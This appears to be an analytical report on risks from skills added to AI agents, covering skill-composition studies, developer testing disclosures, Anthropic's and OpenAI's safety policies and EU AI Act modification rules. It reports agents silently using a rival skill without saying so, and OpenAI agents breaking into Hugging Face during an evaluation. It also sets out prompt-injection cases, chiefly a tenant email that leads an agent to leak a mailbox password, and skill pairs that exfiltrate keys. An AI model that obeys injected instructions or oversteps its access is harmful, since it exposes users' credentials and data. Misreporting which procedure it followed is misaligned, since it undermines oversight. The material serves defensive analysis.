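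SkillsVote has a second set of rules for what an agent learns on the job. After each job, a model splits the record of the work into subtasks and decides whether each success came from a skill, the agent's own exploration, or something else. A subtask can change the library only if it clearly succeeded and produced a reusable discovery.

Zep's service, which also turns past work into skills, has stricter rules about who can say the work succeeded. According to Chalef and colleagues, the strength of a report depends on who sends it. An agent's own claim of success can't support a new skill, but a registered test system or an authorised person can confirm the result. A failed attempt and its successful retry count as one piece of evidence. Every claim in a draft must cite recorded events, which a program then looks up.

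Scans check both the draft and the finished skill for personal data, passwords, and instructions that came from a tool's output. Without that last check, instructions from a hostile web page could end up in a skill. An admitted version never changes, and even restoring an old version creates a new one, so a test report can identify the exact version tested.

Customers can require human review for every skill or only for skills that use certain tools, and a person must give the approval. Customers can also require their own tests, which they run themselves, and a skill that fails one is not admitted.

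If a skill is admitted without such tests, the service calculates a trust value from its record in use. This value is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the skill's success rate. Five confirmed successes in five uses give only 0.57, and 20 in 20 give 0.84. The calculation is suitably cautious, but its evidence comes from customers' own work.

Skills that are good individually can still make a poor library. Liu, Yang and colleagues assembled about 10,000 skills that had passed their quality checks and came from popular projects. Before each task, an agent picked out the relevant ones. On the hard tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 72.1% to 62.1%, while GPT-5.4 mini's rose by 5.3 percentage points. These figures are rough because there are only 30 hard tasks.

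In another experiment, agents had direct access to every skill in a library learned on the job. Their performance fell by an average of 6.7 points on some hard tasks and rose by an average of 3.3 points on others. Selecting relevant skills first reduced the average loss to 6.0 points and raised the average gain to 6.0. The choice of which approved skills to show an agent can therefore matter as much as whether each skill deserved approval.

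### Acceptable skills in unacceptable combinations

Two skills that are acceptable separately can break a security rule together. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They tried to download all 5,128 skills their program found on ClawHub, but got 1,520. Most of the download failures they investigated came from faults in the program, but the sample is still not random.

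A pattern-matching program checked each skill for eight capabilities: reading files, writing files, sending data over the network, accepting incoming connections, reading environment settings (values the computer stores for its programs, such as access keys), starting other programs, using credentials, and reading system information. Ten rules each forbid a combination of two or three of these capabilities. A skill that breaks a rule by itself fails the individual check. The study then counted the pairs of skills that pass individually but break a rule together, and a person reviewed 20 of these cases for each rule.

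| Capabilities that may not occur together | Pairs that broke the rule | Real risks among 20 reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Read files, send data out | 33,708 | 2 |
| Read environment settings, send data out | 17,808 | 5 |
| Use credentials, send data out | 13,568 | 5 |
| Use credentials, read files, send data out | 6,996 | 5 |
| Read system information, send data out | 2,968 | 3 |
| Read environment settings, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
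| Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Send data out, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
| Use credentials, send data out, start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Accept connections, start programs | 56 | 1 |

Only 651 of the 1,520 skills passed the individual check, because many ordinary skills both read files and use the network. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and 47,075 of the pairs (22.25%) broke at least one rule.

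Most of these alarms were false. The program checks words as well as code, so it could flag the phrase "no API keys needed" as using credentials. Wang, Qian and colleagues weighted the reviewed cases by how common each rule's alarms were. They estimate that 18.2% of the alarms were real risks, with a range of 11% to 27%, which would be roughly 4% of all pairs. The estimate depends on one reviewer, who saw two models' verdicts before deciding.

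Even a 4% rate of risky pairs matters when someone installs many skills. If 20 of the passing skills are chosen at random and split into ten pairs, the chance that all ten pairs obey the rules is 0.7775¹⁰, or about 8%, so at least 92% of such sets would set off an alarm. Using the 4% figure instead, at least one set in three would contain a real risk. Real users don't choose skills at random, so these figures only show how quickly the problem grows.

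#### One skill reads a password and another sends data

Suppose the letting agency installs two more skills. One looks up the mailbox password and logs in. The other fills in a contractor's online booking form with whatever text the agent supplies. Their capabilities are:

- mailbox skill: {use credentials}
- booking skill: {send data out}
- both together: {use credentials, send data out}

Each skill passes when tested alone, but the two together break the third rule in the table. The rule exists because an email from a tenant could contain a hidden instruction to put the mailbox password in the "notes for contractor" box. If the agent obeys, it uses the first skill to get the password and the second to send it out. Both skills would have worked as intended, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong in either folder.

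The rule doesn't show whether data would actually pass from one skill to the other. Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) try to determine this in *Scan Before You Install* by tracing the data's path. In their example, a backup skill copies access keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public website. Their scanner matches the file that one skill writes with the file that the other reads, then follows the contents to the upload.

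The researchers ran the scanner on 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub projects that contain skills. It found two dangerous combinations, and they confirmed both with working attacks. One combination could post an agent's conversation history to Slack. The total is far lower than the thousands of risky pairs estimated on ClawHub, partly because the skills came from a different collection, but also because the standard of evidence was stricter.

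Tracing also misses some routes. In the letting agency's case, the password passes through the model's context without going through a shared file. On a benchmark with 267 risky sets of skills, the scanner found 146 using only its fixed rules, and over 95% when a language model could suggest further links. These sets were made for testing, so the scanner may do worse on skills from different authors who never planned for them to be used together.

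### One check for permissions, a million for behaviour

Twenty skills make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Each skill can be included or left out, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible subsets, including the empty one. One more skill adds 20 pairs and doubles the number of subsets.

This growth doesn't matter for rules like those of Wang, Qian and colleagues, which forbid only certain combinations of capabilities. Removing a skill can never add a capability, so if all the installed skills together obey the rules, every subset does too. Their proposed checker therefore tests only the full set. It combines the capabilities of the installed skills with those of the new one and compares the result with the ten rules in less than a thousandth of a second.

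The study tested only pairs of skills, which is enough under these ten rules to find any set that breaks a rule. Every rule with three capabilities includes both capabilities from a rule with two, so a larger set can break a rule only if a single skill or a pair within it already breaks one.

However, the quick check warns only about rules that the installed set didn't already break. If a user accepts a warning about reading files and sending data out, adding a second skill that sends data out will cause no further warning under that rule. The checker's slower mode, which lists the risky pairs, would still report the new pair.

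The check also covers only skills. An agent with its own command line and network access can read files and send data without any skills installed, so the whole agent's permissions need checking. In separate trials, whether models complied with a harmful request depended mainly on the model and the request, not on the pair of skills installed.

Testing an agent's behaviour with all its skills doesn't show how it will behave with fewer. An agent may behave well with 20 skills and badly with 19, because the missing one may have told it to ask before sending anything. Experiments with pairs of skills in *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cost about 87 cents per run. At that price, testing all 190 pairs of the 20 skills on 50 tasks would cost about $8,300, and testing every subset on a single task would cost over $900,000.

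An office has only one set of skills installed at a time, so it can test that set and ignore most of the million possible combinations. But its agent opens only a few of those skills for each job, so the tests cover only the combinations that the test tasks use. Testing combinations is harder for a registry, because its operators don't know what else users have installed.

### What a check of permissions misses

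Two skills can have identical capabilities and give opposite instructions. Yan and colleagues describe a skill for saving notes on unfinished work that tells the agent not to commit anything to the project's version history. With only this skill installed, the agent saved the note and committed nothing. When they added a similar skill that told the agent to commit, the agent used that one instead and committed the work. It completed the task both times, and its reply didn't mention which skill it had used.

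Such overlaps are common. Yan and colleagues estimate from public GitHub projects that 23.5% of installed skills sit alongside another that does the same job. They tested 312 pairs of similar skills in Claude Code with three models, running the original skill both alone and alongside the similar one. Adding the similar skill lowered use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, while adding an unrelated skill lowered it by 5.9. Task completion didn't fall, but the share of the original skill's unique requirements that agents met fell by 5.6 points. Of the 113 runs where the similar skill replaced the original, only one ended with a reply that named the skill used.

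This result should concern any company that puts a safety rule in a skill. So should the same study's finding that agents left the skill unused in 30.3% of runs even with no rival skill installed. A rule that the agent must always obey belongs in the harness, which can enforce it whether or not the agent opens the skill.

An agent can neglect one skill while following another, even where their instructions do not conflict. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) loaded two clashing skill files together and found that most of the instructions the agent dropped did not contradict anything in the other file. Scanning skills for contradictions is therefore not enough to solve the problem.

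Skills also share limited space in the list the agent chooses from. Claude Code caps that list at 1% of the context window. In the experiments with Opus 5, 95.8% of the lists would have lost at least one of the two skills' descriptions under this cap, so Yan and colleagues raised it. Under the normal cap, installing a harmless skill could remove the description that leads an agent to a useful skill.

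Which skill gets used can also depend on the harness. If an employee has a personal skill with the same name as the team's approved one, Claude Code uses the personal copy, while Gemini CLI uses the team's.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tests for two other effects that add no capability. One is that a reassuring verdict from a security-review skill could make an agent more willing to install something harmful. The other is that earlier context could change what an agent thinks it may do without asking. Neither effect would change a list of the agent's permissions.

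Yan and colleagues tested a remedy for competing skills in which the harness blocked the agent's first attempt to open the competing skill and directed it to the original. The agent switched in 96% of cases, which restored the lost requirements. This works only if someone already knows which skills compete and which one the agent should use.

The damage also depended on the model. When Haiku 4.5 opened the rival skill first, it scored 22.1 points lower on the original skill's requirements. Opus 5 scored no lower, because it often read both skills.

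The results of SkillAudit's safety tests varied similarly with the model. On the same set of suspected flaws, the tests confirmed 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, 37% with GPT-5.1 in Codex, and 53% with GPT-5.4 in Codex. Sonnet refused more often. GPT-5.4, the newer OpenAI model, acted on more of the flaws than GPT-5.1, perhaps because it is better at carrying out a skill's instructions. A company that approved its skills with GPT-5.1 and then upgraded to GPT-5.4 could have a less safe agent even if its skills stayed the same.

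## What developers publish about testing, and when they promise to test again

A company that can't test its agent thoroughly has to rely on what the developer publishes. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed what developers had published about 30 widely used agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Perplexity's web browser Comet. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent as of December 31, 2025, such as who makes it, which models it uses and what safety tests its developer reports.

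The researchers studied documents and ran no tests of their own. Seven of them filled in the entries from websites, manuals, papers and demonstrations, and a second person reviewed each entry. They disagreed on 37 of the 1,350 entries and settled these by discussion. Developers had four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% replied, and only four developers sent substantive comments, so developers have not confirmed most of the entries.

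| What the survey found in public documents | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A company safety framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist. The last two rows may therefore include agents whose developers ran tests and kept the results private. HubSpot, for example, reports that a security firm tried to break into its Breeze agents for businesses, but it publishes neither the method nor the results.

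Staufer and colleagues also counted only information about the agent, not the model inside it. Seven of the agents have system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but 25 of the 30 agents disclose no internal safety results. At least two of the seven must therefore be among those 25, probably because their cards describe tests of the model alone. It is also uncertain how many agents have their own cards. The survey lists four (ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), but one of its case studies counts only ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini system.

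Customers who can't see which harness, tools and permissions a test used can't work out whether a later change affects the result. The survey found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56%), compared with about 8% of all other entries. According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 most autonomous agents disclose any safety evaluation of the agent.

These counts are almost a year old, and outside testing has since grown at the largest developers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work on OpenAI's premises to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. In the survey, though, OpenAI and Anthropic were already the only companies with documented third-party testing, so the new assessments do little for other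 companies' customers.

### Anthropic's rule from 2023 to 2026

Customers also need to know when a developer will test again. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of its voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, required a full assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. Either of these conditions was enough:

- The model's results on automated tests in risky subjects improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would improve them.
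- "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated."

*Effective compute* expresses an improvement in performance as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Anthropic planned to track it while training a model, so this condition would have missed improvements from skills, which users add afterwards. The gap could be large, because most of the improvements Davidson and his co-authors reviewed would have exceeded the fourfold limit on their own.

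The six-month condition covered such improvements. In a footnote, Anthropic said that "elicitation methods" included better prompting and agent scaffolding, an older term for much of what a harness does. Skills are plausibly elicitation methods too. Anthropic used elapsed time to account for these methods because it had no better way to estimate their effect. The rule thus assumed that people would get more out of a model over time, and the six months would run out whether or not anyone noticed a particular skill.

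Testers also had to allow for the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use, and to forecast, at least informally, how much better elicitation would raise the results before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind had a similar rule in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. The company aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

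In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In the version history on its website, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A shorter interval limits how long an assessment can stay out of date, but a rushed test can underestimate the model from the start.

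In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced both conditions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Each report covers every model that the company offers to the public and some that it uses internally, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model in two situations:

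- It releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It decides that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those models, either from automated research or from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). It then has 30 days to publish.

This is version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the newest version when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

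The new rule is stricter in that every public model comes up for review at least twice a year. But the policy doesn't require new tests for each report. A Risk Report must include evaluation results for each model, and a model whose weights haven't changed could appear in the next report with its old results.

Both situations that require an extra analysis involve a model. A new version of Claude Code wouldn't require one, and neither would a hundred thousand new skills, even if they greatly extended what an existing model could do. Anthropic could discuss skills in a Risk Report under "additional relevant factors", but it doesn't have to. The rules for these reports also leave out prompting and scaffolding, which were the reason for the old six-month limit.

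#### How the rule has worked since July

The most recent report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. Anthropic lists limitations of its misalignment analysis, including that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, and that misalignment which appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects. An installed skill is part of a model's context, so the second limitation could include bad behaviour that a skill brings out.

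METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, reviewed the report's section on automated research in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 16 weeks after July 15. Four days later, Anthropic published the system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Even a careful and useful outside review can therefore describe models that the developer is about to replace.

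*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of November 10 in which Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for automated research. The company based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A developer could treat skills the same way, by reassessing a model based on the skills users will probably have written for it in six months.

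Later that month, Anthropic stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). During the pause, no such release can trigger an extra analysis, but people will keep writing skills for the models already available. Those models may also stay in use longer, so the regular Risk Reports become more important.

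### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties testing to deployments rather than a fixed schedule. The company measures dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement during "each covered deployment". Covered deployments include every frontier model OpenAI releases, agents that substantially extend what its systems can do, and significant new features that make an existing model's earlier report inapplicable. The framework also mentions "periodic deeper dives" to check that the quicker tests still work, but gives no interval for them.

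OpenAI's rule therefore covers changes to tools and harnesses that Anthropic's leaves out. But it applies only to what OpenAI deploys, which doesn't include skills that users install.

The framework's definitions of dangerous capabilities do account for tools. One way to reach Critical, the highest cybersecurity level, is for "a tool-augmented model" to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model at this level, able to do this "with the right tools and access". A skill can supply some of those tools, so this judgement already covers part of what users might add.

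OpenAI comes closest to describing the problem with skills in its later *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolding and elicitation keep improving. When it decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it records its reasons and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A new skill that adds a dangerous ability would be an obvious condition to include. If customers could see these conditions, they would know which changes to worry about.

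This later framework is weaker on risk assessment after deployment. OpenAI writes that it "may take place", which permits a new assessment but does not require one.

These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* pointed to two signs of growing risk: the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during an evaluation in July, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level.

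The table compares what each policy requires after different kinds of change.

| What changes | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time passes | Full assessment after six months of better elicitation | Risk Report every three to six months | Occasional deeper tests, with no set interval |
| The developer releases a new model | Full assessment if it is "notably more capable" | Extra analysis if it is "significantly more capable" | Tests before release |
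| The developer changes the tools or harness | Covered by the six-month limit | Not mentioned | New tests if the change is significant enough |
| A user adds a skill | Arguably covered by the six-month limit | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but tests count only as a lower bound |

### Who would notice a new skill?

None of these policies would have required a new assessment when the letting agency's office manager wrote her skill for urgent repairs, because they were designed for catastrophic risks. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold, which includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A leaked list of tenants falls far below both thresholds, so even a perfect rule for catastrophic risks would leave most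 offices to manage their own risks.

If a skill did add a catastrophic ability, the developer might have some chance of noticing. When the developer runs the model on its own servers, the skill's description and any instructions the agent opens pass through those servers, but a script's code may not, because it can stay on the user's computer. After release, OpenAI uses automated classifiers, human review and investigations to look for problems. These could reveal that users are doing something testers thought the model couldn't do, but only once somebody has tried it.

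System cards could help users compare their own agents with the tested ones. OpenAI arranges the GPT-6 Astra card mainly by kind of failure, which suits readers who want to know whether one model is safer than another. Readers who want to know how an agent behaves with a particular harness and twenty skills need the configuration behind each result, and a tester's tools may be quite different from those an office uses.

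Platforms leave most of the checking to users. Anthropic, for example, advises them to read a skill's files before installing it. Staufer and colleagues found a similar division of work in products for building business agents. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit offer optional safety modules but publish little about built-in protections. Seven of the 13 business products in the survey have documented guardrails that customers can set up, but no documented sandbox to contain the agent. Nine of all 30 agents surveyed have no documented guardrails.

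By default, HubSpot's Breeze agents need a person's approval before they act, but the customer can turn this off, and agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. Business platforms also generally leave it to the customer to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

It makes sense for customers to choose their own skills, since they know what work they need done, but they can't inspect the model, and the platform can't foresee every use. Staufer and colleagues describe the agent as a joint product in which "neither fully controls or has visibility into the other's contribution". Even if the letting agency's manager reads every line of her new skill, she won't know how the supplier's next model will follow it, and the supplier doesn't know that the skill exists.

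### Testing models instead of configurations

Developers have good reasons to focus on the model. They can't test every combination of skills, and a user can change the combination at any time. Almost all the agents in the survey run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that this lets evaluators concentrate on a handful of models. Testing more often can also lower the quality of the tests, as Anthropic found with its three-month interval.

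OpenAI also argues that some risks are easier to control after release than to measure beforehand. Its example is harmful manipulation, such as a campaign to influence an election. The harm depends on how people use the model across many conversations, so OpenAI thinks monitoring is a better way to address it than testing the model before release.

A developer can also make its conclusions less sensitive to new skills by assuming the worst. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a danger threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Once Astra is rated Critical for cybersecurity, a new hacking skill can't make that rating too low, because Critical is the highest level. Filters on the developer's servers can also check requests and answers regardless of which skills the user has installed. The filters still need new tests, because a skill might split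 a harmful task into steps that each look harmless.

This approach works best for a short list of extreme dangers and is much harder to apply to ordinary work. If the letting agency assumed that its agent would obey every hidden instruction, it would have to block sending and browsing again, which would make the skill for urgent repairs useless. To keep the skill, the agency needs to know how often this agent obeys such instructions with these tools and permissions, which testing the model alone can't show.

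Staufer and colleagues make the same point more generally, arguing that behaviour relevant to safety comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model's capabilities. They also suspect a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level safety frameworks but disclose the evidence selectively. That suspicion is hard to judge from public documents, because outsiders don't know what tests the companies have run but not published.

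But the critics mainly want developers to publish system cards for agents as well as for models. They aren't asking for a test of every possible configuration. At least two agents already had such cards in 2025, so it can be done. A developer could go a little further by testing its agent with some of the most widely installed skills and listing the skills, tools and permissions beside each result. The letting agency's manager could then see, for example, that the developer had never tested the agent with permission to send email.

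## What the law requires when an agent changes

The European Union's AI Act has binding rules for AI products that change after release, which developers can't rewrite as they can their own safety policies. Lawmakers designed those rules for products with a fixed purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants. An agent can take on a new purpose whenever someone adds a skill, so it is often unclear which rules apply and to whom.

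### Models and systems

The Act regulates AI at two levels. A general-purpose AI *model*, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, can do a wide range of tasks, and its developer's duties depend mainly on how capable it is. An AI *system* is a working product, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, and the duties depend mainly on what it is for. The Act doesn't define "agent", but *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent is a system, so when it runs on another company's model, both sets of rules apply and two companies may be responsible.

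Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as *high-risk*. These include systems for listed uses in eight areas, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Before release, the *provider*, normally the company that developed the system, must carry out a *conformity assessment* to check that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a *deployer* and has lighter duties.

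A skill that a user adds can trigger neither the rules for changed models nor the rules for changed systems. Someone who retrains a model heavily enough can become the provider of a new model, but adding a skill doesn't change the model's weights. It does change the system, but most systems aren't high-risk, so they never needed a conformity assessment that the skill could put out of date.

Suppose the letting agency is in Dublin. In February its office manager let the agent browse the web and send email, which invalidated the consultant's main safety finding. Those permissions created the danger, but they wouldn't make the agent high-risk, because the Act classifies agents mainly by purpose and arranging repairs isn't on its high-risk list. A skill that scored prospective tenants' creditworthiness would be on the list even if it needed no new permissions.

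### When a change counts as a substantial modification

For high-risk systems, the Act does have a rule about later changes. A change after release is a *substantial modification* if it meets both of these conditions:

- The provider didn't foresee or plan the change in the original conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose that the provider assessed it for.

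The modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. A customer or other outsider who makes the change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. For the new assessment, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) points to the EU's general guide to product rules, which doesn't require repeating tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

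The law makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems are not substantial modifications if the provider specified, assessed and documented them in advance and the system stays within the limits set at that time.

Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department then uses it to choose existing employees for promotion, gives it their attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If the original assessment didn't anticipate this, it is probably a substantial modification. He finds smaller changes harder to classify:

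- The retailer uses the software for every job it advertises, not only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the software on the past year's applications.
- It changes the scoring weights through the settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version.

A provider can prevent some of these disputes by assessing a wide range of uses before release. This takes more work, but fewer later changes will fall outside the assessment.

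The compliance part of the test is hard to apply in practice because it depends on how a change affects the system's results. Yan and colleagues found that installing a similar skill can lead an agent to neglect the original one. If an HR department installs a second skill for reading CVs, the agent might stop following the first skill's safeguards against bias. The department can't tell from the new skill's folder whether this will happen, so it has to test the agent to find out whether the law requires a new assessment.

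Official guidance could make the test easier to apply. Schnurr suggests lists of changes that do and don't count. He says that new tools, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts can matter, and skills would fit among these. He also points to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products with a similar definition of substantial modification. Under draft guidance on that law, the questions are whether a software update creates new routes for attack, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. An assessor who applied those questions to the letting agency's change in February would immediately notice the new web access and the permission to send email.

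Schnurr warns that if "substantial" is read too broadly, companies might stop improving their systems to avoid paperwork. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the project behind his paper, and such companies would benefit from a narrow reading. He also warns that many small updates could add up to a large change without any of them counting as substantial, and suggests that regulators consider periodically checking their combined effect.

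### Three ways an agent can gain a skill

#### A skill for private use

Someone who writes a skill at home to sort household bills and draft complaints to the electricity company doesn't have to test it, document it or tell anyone about it. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of deployers. The model's developer keeps its own duties, but one household's skill is unlikely to add to them.

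The office manager in Dublin can't rely on this exemption, because she uses the agent for a business. Businesses can also end up using a private author's skill if the author publishes it. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must normally agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and help it needs, but the Act excuses people who publish tools under a free and open-source licence from this requirement. A company that builds a hiring agent from free public skills could therefore be responsible for skills whose authors don't have to give it any information or help.

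#### A skill that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company has a general-purpose agent for office work, and its HR department installs a skill that scores CVs and produces a shortlist. Schnurr considers a company that builds a similar tool by sending CVs and a fixed set of instructions to a general-purpose chat system. He concludes that this company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a new purpose, even though it has made no technical change. The same reasoning should apply to a skill, which is also a set of instructions and begins with a description of its purpose.

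The company would then have to do the conformity assessment, and for hiring it could do this without an outside inspector. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, explains that biometric systems are currently the only ones on the high-risk list that can involve outside assessment bodies. The agent's developer would have to provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The amendments add fines for failing to cooperate. But Schnurr notes that the Act doesn't appear to require the company to tell the developer about the change, so the developer may not know that anyone needs its help.

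The legal position is less clear if HR staff only ask the agent to summarise a CV now and then. A provider may classify a system as not high-risk if it only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk, although the authorities can overrule that classification. An installed skill makes it harder to argue that the use was incidental, because it turns an occasional request into a written procedure that an inspector can read.

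Alternatively, the developer may have been responsible all along. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. On this reading, a developer that advertises its agent for HR work is already the provider of a high-risk system, and a company that installs a CV-screening skill may only be using the agent as intended.

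The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. If the final version keeps this rule, developers will have a strong reason to exclude hiring uses clearly wherever they describe the agent. Customers who add hiring skills anyway would then take on the responsibility as providers, and the developer would no longer have a duty to help them.

#### A skill that the agent writes itself

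The company's agent could also start ranking job applicants without anyone installing a CV skill or deciding that it should. Suppose the agent sorts the office inbox and saves any procedure that works well. Job applications keep arriving, and the manager always opens the strongest ones first, so the agent writes itself a skill for putting them in that order.

Schnurr thinks the rule on changing a system's purpose is ill-suited to this situation, because the purpose comes from the agent's own behaviour, not from anyone's decision to use it for hiring. He leaves open whether the developer or the company using the agent should be responsible. There is a case for the developer, which built the ability to save skills and could have limited it, and for the company, which can see what arrives in its inbox and may be able to turn the feature off.

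If the agent is part of a high-risk system that has already had its conformity assessment, the exception for planned changes might cover the skills it writes. The provider would have to specify in advance what the agent may change and how much its performance may vary. A statement that the agent may write any skill it finds useful probably wouldn't qualify, because it would set no such limits.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A provider would therefore need at least a record of every skill the agent saves. Zep's service keeps such a record, with the evidence for each version. An inspector could use the record to find out what changed, but would need tests to determine whether the system still met the requirements.

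### What applies in December 2026

Most of these rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The amendments of July 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the first of these standards, on quality management, came out that month and the rest were still in development.

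| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The rule that makes a customer the provider is in the postponed part of the Act, so a company that installs a CV skill today doesn't yet have to do a conformity assessment.

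High-risk systems already on the market when the EU AI Act's rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if they haven't changed. According to the Act's preamble, a "significant change" is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. An old hiring agent could therefore stay exempt for years, until somebody adds a skill that changes it enough for all the duties to apply at once. This gives companies a reason to leave old agents unchanged even when they need improving.

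EU data protection law already applies to the company. It limits decisions about people that rely solely on automated processing, and Nannini and colleagues list it among the rules that recruitment agents must follow. It also requires organisations to assess the impact of processing personal data when the risk to people is likely to be high, and to review that assessment, where necessary, when the risk changes. This duty falls on the organisation using the agent, which is more likely than the developer to know about a new skill. But it covers only risks to people from the use of their data.

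The amendments also split supervision between national authorities and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Office supervises developers that supply both a system and the model inside it, with some exceptions, so it would supervise OpenAI as the provider of Codex. National authorities would supervise most Codex customers. If a customer became the provider of a hiring agent by adding a skill, the model and the system would have different providers. A national authority would presumably supervise the hiring agent, and the AI Office would supervise only the model.

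### The Code of Practice for models

Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are risks of large-scale harm from those models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. The Code's drafters expected these duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

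The Code covers models, not systems, but developers that sign it accept that their assessments should consider the software they can reasonably foresee people building around a model. That software includes harnesses and skills, so the model's assessment should consider them even when no rule for high-risk systems applies to the agent.

#### Lighter tests and monitoring

A *trigger* is an event, date or measured value that requires a new assessment. Under the Code, each developer runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points it chooses and justifies. These tests can be automatic. The Code suggests defining the trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power available when the model runs, or *affordances*, meaning what the model has the means to do. Giving a model a command line or permission to send email adds to its affordances.

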